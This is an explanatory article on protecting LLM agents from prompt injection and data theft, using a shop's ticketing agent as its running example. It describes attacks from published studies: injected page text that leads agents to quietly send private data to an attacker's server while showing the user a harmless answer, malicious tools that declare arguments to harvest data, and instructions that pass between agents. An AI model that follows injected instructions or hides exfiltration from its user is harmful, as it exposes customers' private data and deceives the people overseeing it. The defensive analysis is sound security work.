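A model can make this mistake without any attack. The lamp's buyer could also cause it on purpose, with an order note that gets the model to include details of other orders. The ticket would look the same in both cases. A data-flow rule limits which data may reach which tool or destination, and ordinary code enforces it outside the model. The rule can block both tickets because it doesn't depend on why the model included the address.

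### Values the model doesn't write

The operator's template can also add private data to a request through variables that the platform fills in, as Klaviyo's does. If the shop added the customer's email address to `open_ticket` this way, every ticket would include it, including those sent to an outside repair firm. An employee who reviewed only the model's arguments would not see the address.

Klaviyo fills in stored secrets too, and its documentation doesn't restrict them to headers. A token in a URL is easier to leak than one in a header, because web servers and proxies often log the URLs they handle. A token in the body may end up in a stored ticket.

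To help operators find faults, an agent's software may log each call's arguments, the finished request and the response in one place. Anyone who can read the log can then read customers' addresses, even without permission to open their orders. The software should remove tokens before it writes to the log, and the shop should restrict access to the log as tightly as its most sensitive data requires.

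### Requests the user never sees

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent would send private data to a stranger while giving its user an ordinary answer. They studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any web address in the conversation, which adds the page's title, description and text to the model's context. They call an injection through this route "implicit" because the user never asked for the text that contains it.

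Lan and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a tool for web requests and made-up private data in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a page. They put the injected instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and ran 16 combinations of settings 30 times each. A server they controlled recorded any requests it received.

The agent contacted that server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

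In half of the attacks, the agent was supposed to send the data in several pieces, which are harder for a filter to recognize. It contacted the server in 77.1% of those runs, compared with 99.2% when it had to send only one request.

The setup favoured the attacker because the system prompt did little more than explain how to call the tool, the private data was plainly visible, and the model was small. The 88.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current products. The hidden requests are more likely than that figure to carry over to other agents, because an agent's answer and its tool calls are separate outputs, and a check on one doesn't cover the other.

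### Tools that ask for too much

A malicious tool can collect private data simply by declaring an argument for it. In *Les Dissonances* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Li, Cui and colleagues tested this with 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. Their software generated a malicious companion for each tool, described as preparing the real tool's input or checking its output. For example, the companion to an airport-search tool was described as checking the user's location, and it declared an argument for the user's current address.

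Agents based on GPT-4o then worked on tasks that needed the real tool. They also called the companion for 50 of the 66 tools, gave it private task data for 48, and let it corrupt the real tool's input or results for 45. The data included medical searches, addresses and document contents.

Li and colleagues counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack worked in at least one of five rounds, but many attacks worked more often. When the companion ran before the real tool, its median success rate at collecting data was 100% for LangChain tools and 80% for Llama-Index tools. When it ran afterwards, the medians were 30% and 60%.

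Schema validation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker wrote the schema. A validator would confirm that the agent supplied the address in the format the companion tool specifies. The attack requires the operator to install a malicious tool, which is easier to do by accident when tools come in bundles, and LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools. To reduce this risk, an operator can import only the tools a task needs and check why each one needs the arguments it declares.

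### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading private data, reading content that an attacker can influence, and communicating with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to direct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

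The shop's agent meets all three conditions if customers receive copies of tickets. Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, but each has a cost:

| Condition to remove | Change at the shop | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent sees only the order on the employee's screen | Compare orders or look up a customer's earlier ones |
| Untrusted content | A response template drops everything customers write | Pass on delivery instructions |
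| Outside communication | Only staff can read tickets, and the agent has no other way to contact outsiders | Keep the customer informed |

The change in the first row is only partial, since the agent still reads one customer's record. But if that customer also wrote the malicious note, the note could expose only their own order. This may be the least disruptive change for the shop, because most tickets concern a single order.

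Removing untrusted content is harder than it looks, because outsiders' text also arrives in names, addresses, product names and error messages.

Outside communication is also easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes an HTTP request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link the user clicks. A tool that only reads web pages can therefore send data out, because the address it requests can contain information.

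The combination of capabilities matters more than any single tool. GitHub's MCP server had all three by itself, but a user can also assemble them from separate products that are each harmless alone. No vendor controls the result, so Willison advises people who mix tools this way to avoid combining all three.

Removing one condition doesn't stop other kinds of harm. For example, a customer can get the agent to raise a ticket's priority without involving private data or sending any message to the outside.

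### Keeping credentials away from the model

If a token never enters the model's context, the model can't copy it into a note or a web address. The tool's software adds the token after the model writes the call, as in the shop's requests. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, this setup would have protected any credential among the private data.

The separation can fail if the token comes back in a response. For example, a service might quote the whole failed request, including the `Authorization` header, in its error message. The software should remove known secrets from responses before the model reads them.

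Calls caused by an injected instruction still carry the token, though. The shop also can't keep customers' details out of the model's context, as it can the token, because the agent needs them to do its job. Protecting those details requires controlling where they can go.

### Approved destinations

A destination allowlist is a list of hosts that a tool may contact, and ordinary code blocks every other request. Lan and colleagues compared an allowlist with defences that depend on the model, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, the agent contacted the attacker's server in every run, and delimiters around the page's text made no difference. A warning in the system prompt reduced the rate to 66.7%, and the warning and delimiters together reduced it to 56.7%. With the allowlist, the agent still tried to contact the server in every run, but the software blocked every attempt.

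In tests of filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests, nothing got through. But the agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of the runs with one filter and in none with another. These results are hard to interpret because a filter that acts after the model has written its call shouldn't change how often the model tries.

The attacker's server in the allowlist test was clearly outside the approved hosts, but Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could route data through a legitimate site that has been compromised or redirects visitors elsewhere, much as EchoLeak did through an approved Microsoft service.

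An allowlist of hosts also can't distinguish people who use the same host. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent read the private repository and published its contents through the same service. The shop's ticket also goes to an approved host, which then emails it to a customer. For tools that share or publish data, the list has to cover recipients as well as hosts.

### Who may read each value

The shop could also give the agent separate permissions for reading and sending, with one token that can only read orders and another that can only create tickets. On Klaviyo's platform, the operator also chooses which of the agent's skills can call each tool. But if the agent uses a reading tool and a sending tool in the same conversation, it can still copy what it read into what it sends, so the software needs a rule that tracks data from one tool to the other.

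Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe such a rule. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read a value $x$. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read the result:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

The agent may send $z$ to a set of recipients $P$ if every recipient may read it:

$$P \subseteq R(z)$$

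At the shop, staff and the lamp's buyer may read order 4417, while staff and a different customer may read order 4471. If the model uses both orders to write a note, only staff may read the note. The rule allows an internal ticket containing the note, but it blocks one that the ticket service will also email to the lamp's buyer.

Some calls, such as a refund, cause harm without revealing anything, so they need another rule. For these, Kolluri and colleagues require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to make the call. A call that sends data out may satisfy either rule. This lets a user deliberately share private data with someone new, but an injected instruction can't trigger the same exception.

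It is hard to know which data the model used. The cautious approach is to assume that everything in its context influenced everything it wrote. Under that assumption, after the employee's question about order 4471, the shop's software would block every ticket with a customer copy for the rest of the conversation, even if the note mentioned only the lamp.

*Sightline* (2026) describes a way to remove labels from inputs that didn't affect a call. In a test on AgentDojo, a rule that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. With so few calls, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would get through extends to about 10%.

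*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence that labels sensitive records by owner. Software outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When the software must check whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, even if reworded, it uses a separate model that isn't given the conversation.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against people who tried to get someone else's information from an agent. One attack made the request look like ordinary teamwork by asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. Across eight attacks, agents with FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the sensitive items. Agents with a defence that relied on instructions in their prompts leaked 43.8% to 75.6% under the three attacks that Shim and colleagues designed. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared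 with 75.9% for the best alternative.

These tests excluded prompt injection, so they don't show how FlowSeal would handle a malicious order note. They are closer to a case where a customer writes to the shop's agent and asks about someone else's order.

### Asking the user

When the rules don't show whether a call is safe, the software can ask the user to approve it. The employee could see the ticket's text and recipients before the agent files it, and might notice the wrong address. But people who approve many requests often stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

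In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A Hyrax blog post cites more direct evidence from the same announcement: testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

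The shop's employees might do better, because reading a support ticket takes less expertise than reading a shell command. But they would still face the same problem if the agent asked about every ticket.

Data-flow rules can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, needs approval only when a call breaks a rule. It also reads the rules in advance, so it can look for a plan that satisfies them. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, an earlier design with similar rules. This figure was measured on tasks without attacks, on the assumption that the user approves every request on a task the agent completes.

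PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. However, the user has to read the email carefully, because endorsing it would also make any injected instruction in it trusted.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, is meant to make many of these decisions without asking anyone. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it extends a design he proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools. An attacker could still make the second model return a false email address, which the first would then use. CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each value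 came from.

It works as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before it has seen any tool results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the task requires understanding free text, the program passes the text to the reading model, which returns a value in a specified format. The planning model never sees this value.
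4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value made from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags. The interpreter makes the call only if the policy allows it, and can ask the user about the rest.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that planning before reading protects the choice of actions, while the tags protect the data those actions use.

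### The ticket in CaMeL

Suppose the employee asks for a ticket about the cracked lamp in order 4417, with the customer's delivery instructions. The planning model might write this:

```python
order = read_order("4417")
place = ask_reader("Where should the courier leave the parcel?", order.note)
open_ticket(
    order_id="4417",
    priority=2,
    note=f"Lamp shade cracked. Delivery instructions: {place}",
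)
```

`ask_reader` sends the customer's note to the reading model. When the interpreter reaches `open_ticket`, the values have these tags:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The employee's request | Staff and the lamp's buyer |
| Priority | The planning model | Staff and the lamp's buyer |
| `place` | The customer's note | Staff and the lamp's buyer |
| Finished ticket note | The planning model and the customer's note | Staff and the lamp's buyer |

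This ticket would satisfy a shop policy that required the order number to come from the employee and every recipient of the ticket to have permission to read the note.

Suppose the customer's note contains an instruction to look up other orders. Only the reading model receives the note, and that model can't call `read_order`. The program has no step that reads another order, and nothing in the note can add one, so the other customers' details never enter the program.

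If the employee asked for a ticket about "whichever order the customer mentions", the program would have to take the order number from the note. The number's tag would show that it came from the customer, so the policy would block the call or require the employee's approval. If a program used two customers' orders to write one note, the note's tags would allow only staff to read it, so the policy would block sending a copy to either customer.

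The shop still has to serialize the body, because the policy checks the arguments before the software builds the HTTP request.

### What the protection costs

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL originally completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks with newer models. They also tested their own design, RANDORI, which tries out its program on simulated data before running it for real. RANDORI's planning model can mark certain data as trusted before it has seen any of it.

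| Design | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 2 of 432 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so small differences mean little. But turning the policies on nearly halved the number of completed tasks, because many tasks require the agent to act on data from an untrusted source.

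Planning before reading stopped most attacks even without the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain. The tags matter mainly for the other 47, where the plan already includes an action the attacker can use, such as a payment.

The separation can also fail if the user's request is too open-ended. Garby and colleagues found two such failures when CaMeL ran without policies. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planning model wrote a program that would call whichever tool the file named. An employee who asks an agent to "do what the customer's note says" could create the same problem.

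Other tasks fail because the agent can't change its plan after seeing the data. If the order record showed that the lamp came from an outside seller, an ordinary agent could decide to look up the seller, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the planning model included that step beforehand. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's response in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

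CaMeL reduces task completion less with stronger models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Data policies, which these tests did not use, would probably have lowered the rates further.

### Several agents and earlier checks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect a group of them. One agent can put untrusted text into a request to another, whose planning model then treats the whole request as trusted. In their demonstration, an instruction hidden in a database passed through two agents without effect before a third followed it and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

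Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects instructions that contain anything from a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it moves to the next agent. If the shop's agent delegated tickets to a second agent, the second agent's planning model would receive "open a ticket with the supplied text" but not the customer's words.

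Peters-Gill and colleagues tested 949 attacked cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The benefit depended heavily on the model, since the success rate without CaMeL was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks designed for it. Multi-CaMeL's restriction on planning doesn't depend on how well a model resists such attacks, provided the interpreter tracks the data correctly.

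CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it calls any tools, which avoids stopping halfway through a task after some actions have taken effect. It converts the program into a model of all the paths it could take, then looks for one that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to a recipient taken from an untrusted source. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the path and can correct the program. Rules can also cover the order of steps, such as requiring approval before a refund. Policies that depend on actual values still have to be checked as the program runs, and the early check may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops.

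### What CaMeL doesn't protect

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so if an employee pastes a customer's email into it, the planning model reads the email as part of the employee's instructions. The shop would need a separate field for pasted text so that the software could treat it as untrusted data.

It also doesn't check the agent's final answer, as Tallam and Miller point out, so a false claim in a customer's note can still reach the employee.

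An attacker can influence a program without adding any steps. Suppose the plan opens a priority-1 ticket if the customer reports an injury and a priority-3 ticket otherwise. A customer can then get the higher priority by inventing an injury. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that work through a screen. It describes a related attack in which altered images misled the model that checked the screen, even when the software combined several checks.

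The tracking itself can have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could treat untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text, as the ticket program does with `place`. It could also miss private information that affected a value only through the branch the program didn't take. They built RANDORI on a small programming language and used a computer-checked proof to show that the language's tracking rules are correct. Even with correct tags, if a program sends one request for each item in a private list, the receiving server can count the requests and learn the list's length.

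Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison considers this a serious weakness, because even security specialists find access rules hard to get right. If the shop forgets that the ticket service emails customers, its policy will allow the ticket with the wrong address.

False data within a permitted action remains the hardest problem. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, a user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent paid it. The tags correctly marked the details as coming from the file, but the task required the agent to use them. A policy can block this only by refusing all payment details from files, which would also stop legitimate payments. The same trade-off helps explain CaMeL's low completion rate in Wang and colleagues' tests.

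In the ticket program, a customer can still give a false place to leave the parcel, and the policy will allow it because the employee asked for the customer's instructions. The shop could at least have the ticket show those words as a quote from the customer, so whoever sends the replacement knows nobody at the shop has confirmed them.
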